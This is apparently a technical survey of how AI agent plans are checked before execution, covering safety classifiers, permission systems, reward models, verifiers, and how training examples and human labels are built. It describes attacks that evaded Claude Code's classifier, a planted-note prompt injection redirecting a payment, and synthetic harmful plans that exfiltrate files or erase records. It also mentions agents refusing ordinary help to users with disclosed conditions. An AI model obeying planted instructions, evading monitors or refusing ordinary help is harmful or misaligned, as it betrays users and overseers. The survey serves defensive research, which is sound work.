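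Claude Code's classifier also improved after Anthropic gave it more context. Apollo Research, a safety company, had found attacks that got past it. In response, Anthropic added information on whether a repository is public or private, its git status (which reveals uncommitted work that a command might discard), and rules for handling sensitive data. On a held-out set of synthetic attacks, the classifier then caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic made these changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

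### Who could have written the context

Anthropic removed text that the agent or an outsider could have written, and later added facts that the software can check directly, so its two results are compatible. A persuasive explanation from the planner is weak evidence that an action is safe, because the planner would probably write one for a bad action too. A web page or an email may come from an attacker. A repository's visibility setting doesn't depend on what the planner or an attacker says about it. But a planner with enough access may be able to change the setting, so such facts are independent of the planner only when it lacks permission to change them.

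An evaluator can easily mistake a planner's words for the user's. When one agent delegates work to a second, the first agent's instruction appears in the second's transcript where a user message would normally be. A classifier that reads only that transcript will treat the task as fully authorized. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction at delegation, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote.

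*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into the decision on each action. A language model fills in five attributes of a proposed tool call, and fixed rules convert them into a verdict. Two attributes, whether the user wants an action at all and whether the request is clear, depend only on the user's request. The model may also use the proposed call to infer the other three, which are the risk, whether the tool suits the goal, and whether the request justifies the call's arguments.

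Suppose a user asks the agent to refund Bob, and a planted note tells it to pay Eve instead. The payment tool suits the goal, but nothing in the request justifies Eve as the recipient, so the rules deny the call. In tests with five standard types of attack, MetaPermit let no malicious call through. However, the inputs are not strictly separated, because the model's query also includes earlier tool results. If one model fills in all five attributes together, it reads the planted note too, and the first two attributes are safe only if the note doesn't affect its answers.

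None of this helps when the user mentioned the audit only in an email to colleagues. Claude Code's agent could read that email with a tool, but its classifier would not see the result. If the classifier could see the user's email, it could take the audit into account, but anyone who can email the user could also tell it that the audit was over. A possible compromise is to let such material count against a plan but never in its favour. A forged email could then delay a good plan but not authorize a bad one, and the user would have to confirm directly that a real audit had ended.

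### Personal traits and the cost of holding them

Users rarely mention their personal circumstances in a request. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an over-the-counter painkiller, which is safe for most healthy adults but can seriously harm someone who takes anticoagulants. The paper's system uses a user's chat history to build a profile that includes health, finances, personality and emotional state. It uses the profile and the current request to write safety criteria for that user, and a component called the Plan Monitor checks the agent's planned steps against these criteria. The monitor can pass the plan, limit how the agent uses its tools, or request a new plan.

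Wu and colleagues tested PSG-Agent on about 2,900 requests for which the right decision, to allow or refuse, depends on the user. It was right 79.7% of the time. GPT-4o, the model it runs on, was right 61.9% of the time with the request alone and 61.7% with the chat history added. The model evidently needed a procedure for finding what mattered in the chat history, as well as the history itself. PSG-Agent still allowed 38% of the requests it should have refused.

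Those figures are for the whole system's decisions on requests, so they don't measure how well it judges plans. In a separate test, three language models graded the agent's responses and actions for safety. Removing the Plan Monitor lowered the share they rated safe from 91.2% to 78.0%, which suggests that the plan check contributes to safety.

When building user profiles from chat histories, the system correctly extracted health and psychological conditions 89% of the time, but personality and emotional state only 61%. GPT-4o wrote those histories to reflect known profiles, so accuracy would probably be lower on real conversations. If a profile is wrong, a reasonable plan could be blocked because of a trait the user doesn't have.

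Accurate information can mislead a model too. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to chat assistants with and without harmless memories of the user. With GPT-4o, the share of harmful answers rose from 14.5% without memories to between 24.5% and 29.3% with them, depending on the memory system. The increase was concentrated in requests on the same subject as the memories. In one example, memories of hiking led the assistant to mistake a harmful request for an innocent question about campfires. The study tested chat answers, not plans or evaluators, but a plan evaluator that reads the same memories as the planner may make the same mistake.

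Personal information can also make an agent too cautious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the agent's tasks fixed and varies what it knows about the user, including whether the user has disclosed a mental health condition. It measures performance on both harmful and benign tasks. Without the benign tasks, an agent that refused ordinary help to people with a disclosed condition could look safer than one that helped them.

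A system that uses a user's traits must hold data that many people would prefer not to share. PSG-Agent keeps a profile of each user and a ledger of their recent violations. Its Plan Monitor receives the safety criteria rather than the profile, which sensibly limits exposure, but a criterion that forbids certain painkillers still reveals something about the user's health. Records of the checks are also sensitive. By default, Codex keeps transcripts of its review sessions, which can include the user's messages and tool results.

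An evaluator can exceed what the user authorized just by collecting context. If it opens the user's medical records to check a plan to buy painkillers, it has read private data that the user never mentioned in the request. If the planner opened the same records, that would count as excess under OverAct's literal standard.

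## How a plan evaluator is trained

The simplest plan evaluator needs no training. A developer gives a general language model the goal and the plan and asks it to find the mistakes. Training an evaluator is worthwhile only if it does better than the untrained one.

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 100 episodes of simulated household tasks. The plans were action sequences that people had already carried out, including mistakes such as picking up a remote control while cooking. A prompted model, the judge, read the goal and the whole sequence, then listed steps to remove and steps that were missing. A second model made the corrections, and the two repeated this for up to five rounds.

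In a single pass, the four judges found between 68% and 80% of the errors, compared with 22% for a set of rules. When they flagged something, they were right at least 85% of the time. Further rounds raised the share of errors found by about 5 percentage points on average, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 2.5 went from 74% to between 84% and 89%, depending on which model made the corrections, while DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 68% or fell.

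The judges tended to miss waste that was visible only by comparing distant steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. But they could find many errors without knowing anything about the user, like an unnecessary remote control in a plan for cooking. Finding errors in the shared-drive plan requires knowing something about the user.

A plan evaluator is a model trained on examples of good and bad plans. The next section covers where these examples come from. The main designs differ in their inputs, their outputs and the error that training minimizes.

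| Design | Input | Loss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reward model | The context and one plan at a time | −log σ(r(c, p₁) − r(c, p₂)), where p₁ is the preferred plan | One score per plan |
| Generative verifier | The context and a proposed plan or action | −log of the probability of each next word in a correct critique | Written reasons and a verdict |
| Graph verifier | The request, and the plan as a graph | Ranking and classification errors on damaged plans | A plan score, and a risk for each step and link |

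### Learning from pairs of plans

A person may struggle to rate a plan at 3.1 but can usually say which of two plans is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that people choose each plan with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the plan's score:

P(p₁ preferred to p₂, given c) = exp(r(c, p₁)) / [exp(r(c, p₁)) + exp(r(c, p₂))].

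Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(c, p₁)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = r(c, p₁) − r(c, p₂). This function of Δ is the sigmoid, σ(Δ), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the scores are equal. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability, summed over all pairs, so the loss for one pair is

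L = −log σ(r(c, p₁) − r(c, p₂)).

The slope of L with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so training changes the model a lot when it gave the person's preferred plan a low probability, and very little when it gave that plan a high one.

A toy reward model with three weights is enough to show one update:

r(c, p) = uA + vD + wAD.

A is 1 if the context mentions an audit and 0 if not. D is 1 if the plan deletes the old files and 0 if it compresses them. Suppose the model starts with u = 0, v = 1 and w = 0, so it scores deletion higher for every user. The user with the audit prefers compression. Compression (p₁) scores 0 and deletion (p₂) scores 1, so Δ = −1, σ(Δ) = 0.27 and L = 1.31.

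With a learning rate of 1, each weight changes by 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 times the difference between its feature's values in p₁ and p₂.

| Weight | Feature in p₁ (compress) | Feature in p₂ (delete) | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, for an audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v, for deletion | 0 | 1 | −0.73 | 0.27 |
| w, for deletion during an audit | 0 | 1 | −0.73 | −0.73 |

Deletion now scores 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46 for this user. The model's probability for the user's actual choice has risen from 0.27 to 0.61, and the loss has fallen to 0.49.

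The next pair comes from the user without an audit, who prefers deletion. Because A is 0, the update changes only v, which rises to 0.70. Deletion now scores 0.70 for this user and −0.03 for the user with the audit, while compression scores 0 for both. After two updates, the model ranks the plans correctly for both users, though by a margin of only 0.03 for the user with the audit.

The weight u did not move, and no number of further pairs will move it, because both plans in a pair share the same context. The same holds for a model of any size. Any reward can be written as

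r(c, p) = a(c) + b(p) + g(c, p),

where a depends only on the context, b depends only on the plan, and g is whatever remains. In the difference between two plans, a(c) cancels:

Δ = b(p₁) − b(p₂) + g(c, p₁) − g(c, p₂).

The b terms are the same for every user, so only g can rank deletion above compression for one user and below it for another. If g were zero and the two users kept making opposite choices, the model could do no better than score the plans equally, with a loss of log 2, or 0.69, per pair. Learning that audits are serious would not reduce this loss, so the model has to learn how an audit should affect the score for deletion. The training pairs must therefore include deletions proposed during audits, because training doesn't change w when A is 0.

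Because of this cancellation, adding 5 to every score in one user's context leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't make scores comparable between users. The model can pick the best of several plans for one user, but a rule such as "block any plan that scores below 2" doesn't mean the same thing for every user.

Labels on single plans avoid this problem. If y is 1 for a plan the user accepted and 0 for one the user rejected, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

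L = −y log σ(r(c, p)) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(r(c, p))).

Here a(c) does not cancel, and σ(r) estimates the probability that this user accepts this plan. That is close to E(c, p), provided the labelers understood what the plans would do.

PlanCritic, an early evaluator of users' preferences over formal plans, used this loss. Burns, Hughes and Sycara (2024) built it for a simulated task of clearing debris from a waterway, in *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance*. A user might ask that a scout vessel visit the endpoint only once. A small neural network took as input a numerical encoding of each step alongside an encoding of the request, and estimated whether the plan satisfied the request. It trained on examples split evenly between plans that did and did not, and reached 75% accuracy on held-out examples.

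The network was used to catch mistranslations. GPT-4 turned the user's wish into a PDDL constraint, a search procedure generated variations on that constraint, and the network scored the plan that each variation produced. The final plans respected the wish 47.65% of the time, compared with 32.49% when the system used GPT-4's translation alone. An evaluator that is wrong a quarter of the time can evidently still help to choose among alternatives. However, the wishes in its training data began as formal constraints, so the exact validator VAL could determine which plans broke them. No such validator exists for everyday plans, where the relevant context may be an informal remark, such as one about an audit.

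### A trained evaluator against a prompted one

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a pairwise reward model on people's choices between whole written plans. The plans were for repairing harm an agent had already done, such as posting a file of employee data in a public channel.

Twenty people first compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. Li and colleagues used these explanations to write a rubric with eight criteria: comprehensiveness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, long-term resolution, side harms, communication, and respect for the user's autonomy. In the main study, 230 people rated 1,130 pairs on these criteria and said which plan they would want if the harm had happened to them.

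They preferred fast, focused plans, and comprehensiveness counted against a plan. The weight of some criteria depended on the situation. For example, respect for autonomy had no reliable effect overall, but it mattered more in scenarios about mental health support. This interaction between context and plan is the part of the reward that g has to capture.

The reward model was a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. It took the scenario, the state of the computer and a plan as input, and returned a score. Training took less than half an hour on one GPU. The comparison model was GPT-4.1, which received the rubric in its prompt and compared the candidate plans two at a time.

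The test had 50 tasks on a simulated desktop. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten candidate plans, and each evaluator chose one for the agent to follow. People then judged the finished runs rather than the plans, watching recordings of two runs at a time and picking the better one. Li and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices and expressed the results on a scale like that of chess ratings.

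| Comparison | How often people prefer the first | Lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model against the agent alone | 66.7% | 120 |
| GPT-4.1 with the rubric against the agent alone | 60.7% | 75 |
| Trained reward model against GPT-4.1 with the rubric | 56.5% | 45 |

Human judges ranked the trained model first, but its lead over GPT-4.1 was within the margin of error. When Li and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 judge written summaries of the runs, the order reversed, and the rubric-based system won 59.8% of the comparisons. GPT-4.1 had also chosen that system's plans, so it may have favored its own choices.

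Both evaluators clearly beat the agent alone, but the agent alone had no separate written plan, so part of their lead may come from having any plan. Having the agent follow one of the ten candidate plans at random would have separated the effect of having a plan from the effect of the evaluator's choice.

A very small model trained on about a thousand pairs did roughly as well as a far larger one with a detailed prompt. The small model also needs only ten scores to rank ten plans, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 judgements.

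In this study, context meant the situation rather than the individual user. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.15). The model therefore learned something like people's average preferences, which may fit an individual user poorly.

### Verifiers that write out their reasons

A generative verifier learns to write critiques and verdicts by predicting the next word, like any language model. If the words of a correct critique are v₁, ..., vₙ, the loss is

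L = −Σ log P(vₜ | context, proposal, v₁, ..., vₜ₋₁).

The verdict is simply the last word, so the model learns to reach it by way of the reasons.

Singhi, Bialas and colleagues trained such a verifier in *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) to judge single actions by a simulated household robot. They had thousands of successful runs but almost no failures, so they used OpenAI's o3 to rewrite each successful run with realistic mistakes, such as fetching the wrong object, and to write a critique and a yes-or-no verdict for every action. They then trained the 3-billion-parameter verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions.

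Before each step, the planner proposed 16 candidate actions, and the verifier wrote five critiques of each. An action's score was the share of its critiques that ended in a "yes" verdict, and the robot carried out the action with the highest score. In one case, the user had asked the robot to move a "sports object", and the planner proposed picking up a sponge. The verifier wrote that a sponge is not a sports object and rejected the action.

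Averaging helps because a single critique can be wrong. If each verdict were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of five would be right 84% of the time. Critiques from one model tend to make the same mistakes, though, so the real gain is smaller.

On the first benchmark, LangR, the robot completed 65% of tasks without a verifier, 64% when the same small model acted as an untrained verifier, and 71% with the trained verifier. On the second, EB-ALFRED, the success rates were 44%, 44% and 49%. Generating several candidates and having an untrained model choose among them therefore did not improve the success rate on either benchmark. The trained verifier also helped a planner more than 20 times its size, raising its success rate from 30% to 38%. But on EB-ALFRED tasks that describe objects by their appearance, the small planner's success rate fell from 48% to 41%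 with the trained verifier.

Singhi and colleagues also trained a version of the verifier that wasn't given the robot's camera image, and it did just as well on LangR, probably because it could read the planner's reasoning, which describes the scene. If that description is wrong, this verifier has no way to detect the error, so it isn't an independent check on the planner. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from Claude Code's classifier partly to avoid this kind of dependence.

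Reinforcement learning can train a generative verifier further by rewarding correct verdicts, however the model reaches them. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this for solutions to mathematics problems. Its verifier first imitated 15,000 worked checks, some of which ran Python code. It then trained on 50,000 more samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

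The verifier, which had 4 billion parameters, picked a correct solution from 128 candidates 79.0% of the time on one standard mathematics test. A 70-billion-parameter reward model that returned only a score did so 55.4% of the time. Most of that gap did not come from the special training, because a reasoning model the same size as the verifier reached 72.4% without it. Mathematics also has right answers to train on, while questions about what a user wants often don't.

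### Scoring each step and link

A verbal critique can miss errors in a plan that reads well. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that sends each of two image files to the tool meant for the other. Each step sounds sensible by itself, but the steps are connected incorrectly.

The evaluator checks a whole plan before execution and represents it as a graph. Each node is a step, labelled with its description and tool, and each link records that one step follows or depends on another. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and updates it over three rounds, using the numbers of neighbouring nodes, the features of the links and an encoding of the user's request, so that each step's numbers reflect the steps around it. The network then outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the plan, a risk for each step that it uses the wrong tool, and a risk for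 each link that something is missing there.

To get training examples, Hao and colleagues damaged correct plans by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting steps, or merging several steps into one. Each kind of damage has a penalty k, and the target score for the plan is exp(−k/τ), where τ is a constant. An undamaged plan has k = 0, so its target is 1.

The network first learns to score whole plans, using two losses together. Cross-entropy pulls each score towards its target. A ranking loss compares two plans i and j for the same request, where j has more damage:

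L = max(0, 0.2(kⱼ − kᵢ) − zᵢ + zⱼ).

Here z is the plan's score before the sigmoid. If the costs are 1 and 3, the loss is zero only when the less damaged plan scores at least 0.4 higher. Any part of the score that depends only on the request cancels in this comparison, as in the pairwise loss, but the cross-entropy term sets the overall level of the scores. The network then learns to locate the damage from another cross-entropy loss for each step and link.

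If a plan's score is too low, a language model makes up to three edits at the risky places, and the system keeps the result only if the score rises. The table shows the percentage of plans that exactly matched the reference plan when GPT-4o wrote each plan in one go.

| Dataset | No check | GPT-4o revises its own plan | Rules check the links | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 34.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 43.8 |
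| Multimedia | 49.6 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 58.6 |
| DailyLife | 72.8 | 48.2 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| UltraTool | 36.8 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 42.8 |

GPT-4o made its plans worse on all four datasets when it revised them without a diagnosis. When Hao and colleagues replaced the graph network with one that passes no information between steps, accuracy on HuggingFace fell to 33.0%, which is lower than with no check.

These figures measure agreement with one reference plan, so a different plan that works equally well counts as a failure. More importantly for plan evaluation, the network receives no information about the user beyond the request. It might detect that a plan deletes files without first listing them, but it would give the deletion plan the same score with or without the audit.

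### When special training pays

General models have improved so much that a developer may not need a specially trained evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* gets better evaluations from a general model without further training by changing how the score is read. Its experiments cover finished trajectories, but the method would apply to plans too.

An ordinary prompted judge outputs its most probable rating. Suppose it gives one trajectory a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of deserving a 5, and gives another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. It rates both 4, so they tie. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* instead averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 4.4 and 4.1. It also uses a 20-level scale, repeats the evaluation, and averages over separate criteria. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the ordinary judge tied in 26.7% of single comparisons, while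 the averaged scores never tied. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%, which suggests that the model's errors are far from independent.

Finer scores break ties but can also produce more wrong answers. For one pair of trajectories, the ordinary judge tied in 88 of 100 attempts and was right in the other 12, while the finer scores were right 77 times and wrong 23 times. The finer scores are better if the system must pick one of the two, but when checking a plan, a tie could have been a useful reason to ask the user.

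On videos of robots, a general model with 35 billion parameters chose the better run 87.4% of the time with this finer scoring, compared with 70.8% with ordinary ratings. Two reward models trained on robot data, one of them on about a million comparisons, scored 81.4% and 78.8%. They were much smaller, with 8 and 4 billion parameters, so these results don't isolate the effect of training. Finer scoring also cut the average error of the 8-billion-parameter trained model from 1.11 to 0.72, so developers can combine it with training on robot data.

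Together with the household robot and harm-recovery experiments, this suggests that training can partly substitute for model size. Training is most likely to help when the evaluator must be small enough to run before every action, or when people's preferences differ from what a general model assumes and someone has collected labels that show the difference. A developer who can use a strong general model should probably try finer scoring first. None of these experiments tested whether a plan suits a particular user.

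### Conditioning on the user

An evaluator can take in information about the user in three main ways. The most direct is to put the information in the prompt as text, so the evaluator can use a new fact as soon as it appears. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested this with planners rather than evaluators, on 47 planning tasks with nine synthetic users. Giving the planners labelled blocks of context, with instructions for resolving conflicts between them, produced plans that followed the users' preferences better than retrieving the users' past decisions did. Adherence scores were 0.144 to 0.210 higher across three models, and removing the instructions lowered scores by up to 0.209. An evaluator would face the same kind of conflict, for instance between a standing preference for deleting old files and a recent message about an audit.

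Another way is to learn a vector for each user, a short list of numbers that represents their tastes. In a simple version, the reward is

r(c, p, user) = z · f(c, p),

where f describes the plan in terms that all users share and z holds this user's weights. Say f measures space freed and caution, with invented values of (0.9, 0.1) for deletion and (0.4, 0.8) for compression. A cautious user with z = (0.3, 0.7) gives deletion 0.34 and compression 0.68. A user with z = (0.8, 0.2) gives them 0.74 and 0.48, and so prefers deletion.

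The system estimates the vector z from the user's earlier choices, so it has little information about a new user. A vector also represents stable tastes better than temporary facts. For example, choices the user made last year would not reflect an audit that began last month, and the user couldn't spot the omission by reading the vector.

With a per-user rubric, the evaluator checks each plan against a list of written criteria, such as "keep anything the auditors may need". PSG-Agent's safety criteria work this way. The user can read and correct the rubric, but may not notice a missing criterion.

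Researchers have mostly tested personalized reward models on written answers, not plans, with mixed results. For *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the user's personal rubric and one that avoided it. Reward models then had to pick the one that followed the rubric. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

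By default, the models saw no profile of the user, so that figure mainly measures how much personal tastes overlap with general ones. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general. On questions about society and culture, for example, human raters rated their helpfulness 4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.97 for the preferred answers. A model could therefore have picked some of the right answers on quality alone.

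Reward models built for personalization did worse. VPL, which learns a user vector, scored between 58% and 67%, and PAL scored close to chance. But the benchmark has only one question per user, and some of these methods normally learn from several, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would work for someone with a long history. Ma and colleagues also report that adding raw profiles to standard reward models makes them less accurate, because those models weren't trained on profiles. Putting context in the prompt is therefore safe only for a model that has learned to use it.

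*PersRM-R1* (2025) reports much higher accuracy, 93.8% and 94.6% on two other test sets, for a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about a person's preferences before it judges. Reward models that return only a score did poorly on the same tests, which suggests that reasoning helps with personal preferences. The tests are too different from Ma and colleagues' to rank the methods against each other. No one has tested whether reasoning also helps an evaluator connect an old message about an audit to a plan to delete files.

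## Where training examples come from and what human approval is worth

An evaluator needs examples of deletions proposed during audits, but few exist ready-made, and each needs a judgement of whether the plan was good.

### What one example has to contain

A complete training example has five parts.

| Part | On the shared drive | Why the evaluator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The request, the audit message and the folder list, as they stood when the agent proposed the plan | The same plan can suit one user and not another |
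| Plan | List the old files, delete them, report the free space | This is what it judges |
| Alternatives | Compress the old files instead | A user may accept deletion only because nobody offered anything better |
| Label | The user rejected deletion | This is what it learns to predict |
| Reason | The auditors need those records | Without it, the model may attribute the rejection to the wrong thing |

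The context has to stop at the moment of decision. If it also includes a later message in which the user complains about lost records, the model will learn to look for complaints, which don't exist yet when it has to judge a new plan.

Developers often refuse a request without giving a reason, which leaves the refusal ambiguous. The user may have rejected the deletion because of the audit, because they like files compressed first, or because they had asked only for a list. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such decisions and surveyed another 115. After one interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The researchers recommend that tools let users specify whether they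 are refusing one action, such as reading a password file, or every approach that needs the password. An evaluator can't learn which of these the user meant from a log that records only the refused command.

### Four sources of labels

| Source | What the label measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | Which of two plans looks better before either runs | Faults that appear only when someone carries out the plan |
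| Approvals and refusals | Whether a user let a plan or action go ahead | Whether the user read it, and why they decided as they did |
| Outcomes | What happened when the agent carried out the plan | Plans that nobody ran, and harm that appears later |
| Synthetic faults | Whether the example contains a fault that someone inserted | Faults that nobody thought of, and what real users would accept |

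Outcomes bear directly on E(c, p), which is about whether the user would accept the results, but a developer sees them only for plans that an agent ran, and those are not a random sample. Suppose agents propose 100 deletions during audits and users reject 90 of them. The 10 that go ahead are mostly cases where the audit is nearly over, and 8 of them turn out well. A model trained on these outcomes will learn that deleting files during an audit works 80% of the time. If the other 90 would all have gone badly, the true figure is 8%.

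This problem gets worse as the existing check improves, because a good check rejects the plans whose outcomes would be most useful for training. Running rejected plans on a copy of the drive would supply some of the missing outcomes, such as which files disappear, but not others, such as whether an auditor asks for those files three months later.

### Inserting faults into harmless plans

A developer who waits for agents to misbehave collects few examples. Anthropic's test set of 52 overeager actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out actions nobody noticed.

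Hao and colleagues trained GNNVerifier by inserting faults into good plans, which avoids the wait and means the label is known in advance. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to detect safety risks in whole plans before execution. It introduces a data generator called AuraGen, an evaluator called Safiron that is trained on AuraGen's output, and a test set called Pre-Exec Bench.

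AuraGen first gives a language model a description of an environment, its tools and some constraints. The model writes a user request and a harmless plan for it. AuraGen then picks one of eight kinds of risk, such as privacy violations, financial loss or unauthorized actions, and has a model rewrite the plan in one of four ways. The shared-drive examples here are invented.

| Strategy | What changes | On the shared drive |
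|---|---|---|
| Single step | One action becomes harmful | Delete every file, not only the old ones |
| Several steps | A harmful sequence replaces neighbouring steps | Copy the files to a public server, then erase the record of the copying |
| New branch | The plan abandons its task partway | List the files, then search them for passwords and email those out |
| Bridged branch | Harmful steps replace the middle, but the last step stays | List the files, delete the backups, report the free space |

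A bridged plan is a demanding test, because it still appears to finish the job.

Rewriting one step can break the steps after it. If the inserted action deletes a file that the next step has to read, the plan no longer makes sense, and an evaluator could learn to detect nonsense when it should be detecting harm. AuraGen therefore uses a reward model to score each rewritten plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

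- whether the inserted action fits the sequence
- whether the next step can still run
- whether the harm would be worth an attacker's trouble
- whether the example explains the risk adequately
- whether the risk has the right category

Huang and colleagues trained this reward model on 300 examples scored by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. In a pilot study, the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's scores and people's ranged from 0.46 to 0.88, depending on the criterion and the group of raters.

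Keeping only the examples above a fixed score made little difference. Huang and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict, from the five scores, whether human reviewers would keep an example. In a trial with 4,000 training examples, this filter raised the share of detected risks that the evaluator categorised correctly from 55.6% to 60.2%. But the reviewers made their decisions during the construction of Pre-Exec Bench, so the filter favours training examples that resemble the test, even though Huang and colleagues describe the benchmark as strictly held out. This probably inflates the headline result only slightly, since the evaluator already told risky plans from harmless ones with 93.9% accuracy without the filter.

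Safiron has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 20,000 generated examples. For each plan it outputs a verdict, a risk category and a short explanation. It first imitated correct answers and then went through reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for recognizing a harmless plan, or for recognizing a risky plan and naming the right category. It was 0.5 for recognizing a risky plan but naming the wrong category, and 0 otherwise.

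The learning algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each example several times and compares each reward rᵢ with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose four answers about one risky plan receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the values of A are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four had received the same reward, every A would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the example.

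The ratio of risky to harmless plans mattered more than the number of examples. Safiron caught 15 to 20 percentage points more of the risky plans when Huang and colleagues trained it on four risky plans for every harmless one, rather than one risky plan for every three harmless ones. They settled on the four-to-one ratio. Training on 10,000 examples instead of 2,000 often added only 2 to 5 points.

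That mix makes an evaluator's probabilities unreliable, because it is very different from the mix an agent produces. Suppose an evaluator trained on it gives a plan a 90% chance of being risky, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the agent's real plans are risky, the starting odds are 1 to 99 rather than the 4 to 1 in the training mix. The corrected odds are 9 × (1/99) / 4, or about 0.023, which is a chance of about 2%.

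Safiron did far better on Pre-Exec Bench than general models that Huang and colleagues only prompted. The benchmark has 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. These counts are enough to calculate the last column from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Risky plans missed | Harmless plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9% | 2.7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 39.8% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 20.7% | 49% |
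| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 17.8% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 1.0% | 95% |

GPT-5 is probably better at recognizing harmless plans than this result indicates, and the scoring may partly explain the gap. The prompt told models to answer "There are no risks in these actions" when they found none, and the test recognized a harmless verdict by matching that sentence. A general model that added a mild caution to a harmless plan would have failed. Safiron had practised this format on thousands of examples. It had also trained on the same kinds of inserted fault that the benchmark contains.

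A smaller test is more reassuring. Two experts edited harmless plans by hand to make them harmful for two multi-agent systems, and the test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans for each system. Safiron, with an added component that standardizes the format of plans, was somewhat less accurate than on the benchmark but still above 90%. It is less reliable at identifying why a plan is risky. On the benchmark, it named the right category for only 64.6% of the risky plans it caught.

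Other generators are designed to remove superficial clues. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs each risky example with a harmless one in similar wording, and *StepGuard* generates safe and unsafe continuations of the same opening steps. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes a generator of whole trajectories that sets whether and where each run will go wrong before the run is written. A label made this way is correct only if the model that writes the run follows the instruction.

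People can check such labels. Ning and colleagues inserted unintended subgoals, such as deleting a particular file, into harmless runs, and collected other runs in which attacks had succeeded. Three annotators labelled each action and agreed very closely (Fleiss' κ of 0.84). In Li and colleagues' harm-recovery study, a similar measure of agreement on people's preferences was 0.15. Inserted faults are evidently much more clear-cut than most of what users care about in a plan.

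They also leave out the kind of fault that matters on the shared drive. In AuraGen's examples the fault is in the plan, so an evaluator can find it without knowing much about the user. The plan to delete old files is bad only because of the audit. A developer could produce examples of this kind by copying one, adding the audit message to one copy and labelling only that copy bad. Both copies would contain the same plan, so the model could tell them apart only by learning how audits affect deletions. Pochampally already tests single actions this way, using matched pairs that keep the action and change the instruction.

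### Whether people prefer the plans that help them

Reward models usually learn from people's preferences, on the assumption that people can recognize what will help them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for plans in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They built an interface called Planorama, in which 126 people answered 300 multi-step questions, some of them maths word problems and the rest trivia questions that required combining several facts. Each question came with two plans written by a language model. A plan listed what to work out at each step but did not give the answers.

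Before starting, the person saw both plans and picked the one they expected to be more helpful, or called it a tie. The interface then assigned one at random, regardless of their choice, and revealed it one step at a time. People had 180 seconds, with a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. Balepur and colleagues collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions. Because the assignment was random, they also learned what happened with plans people would have rejected, which ordinary outcome data leaves out.

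Nobody could try both plans for a question, because after one attempt they might know the answer. A plan could therefore look good merely because better solvers happened to get it. To separate the two, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each person j a skill θⱼ, and each combination i of a question and a plan a difficulty βᵢ and a number γᵢ for how sharply it separates strong solvers from weak ones. The probability of a correct first answer is

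P(correct) = σ(γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)),

where σ is the sigmoid again. They fitted a similar model to the time that people took over correct answers, so that a low β means people solved the question accurately and quickly. The question is the same for both plans, so any difference in β comes from the plans.

A hypothetical example shows why the correction matters. Suppose γ is 1 and the difficulty is −0.5 with plan A and 0.5 with plan B.

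| | With plan A | With plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong solver (θ = 1) | 82% | 62% |
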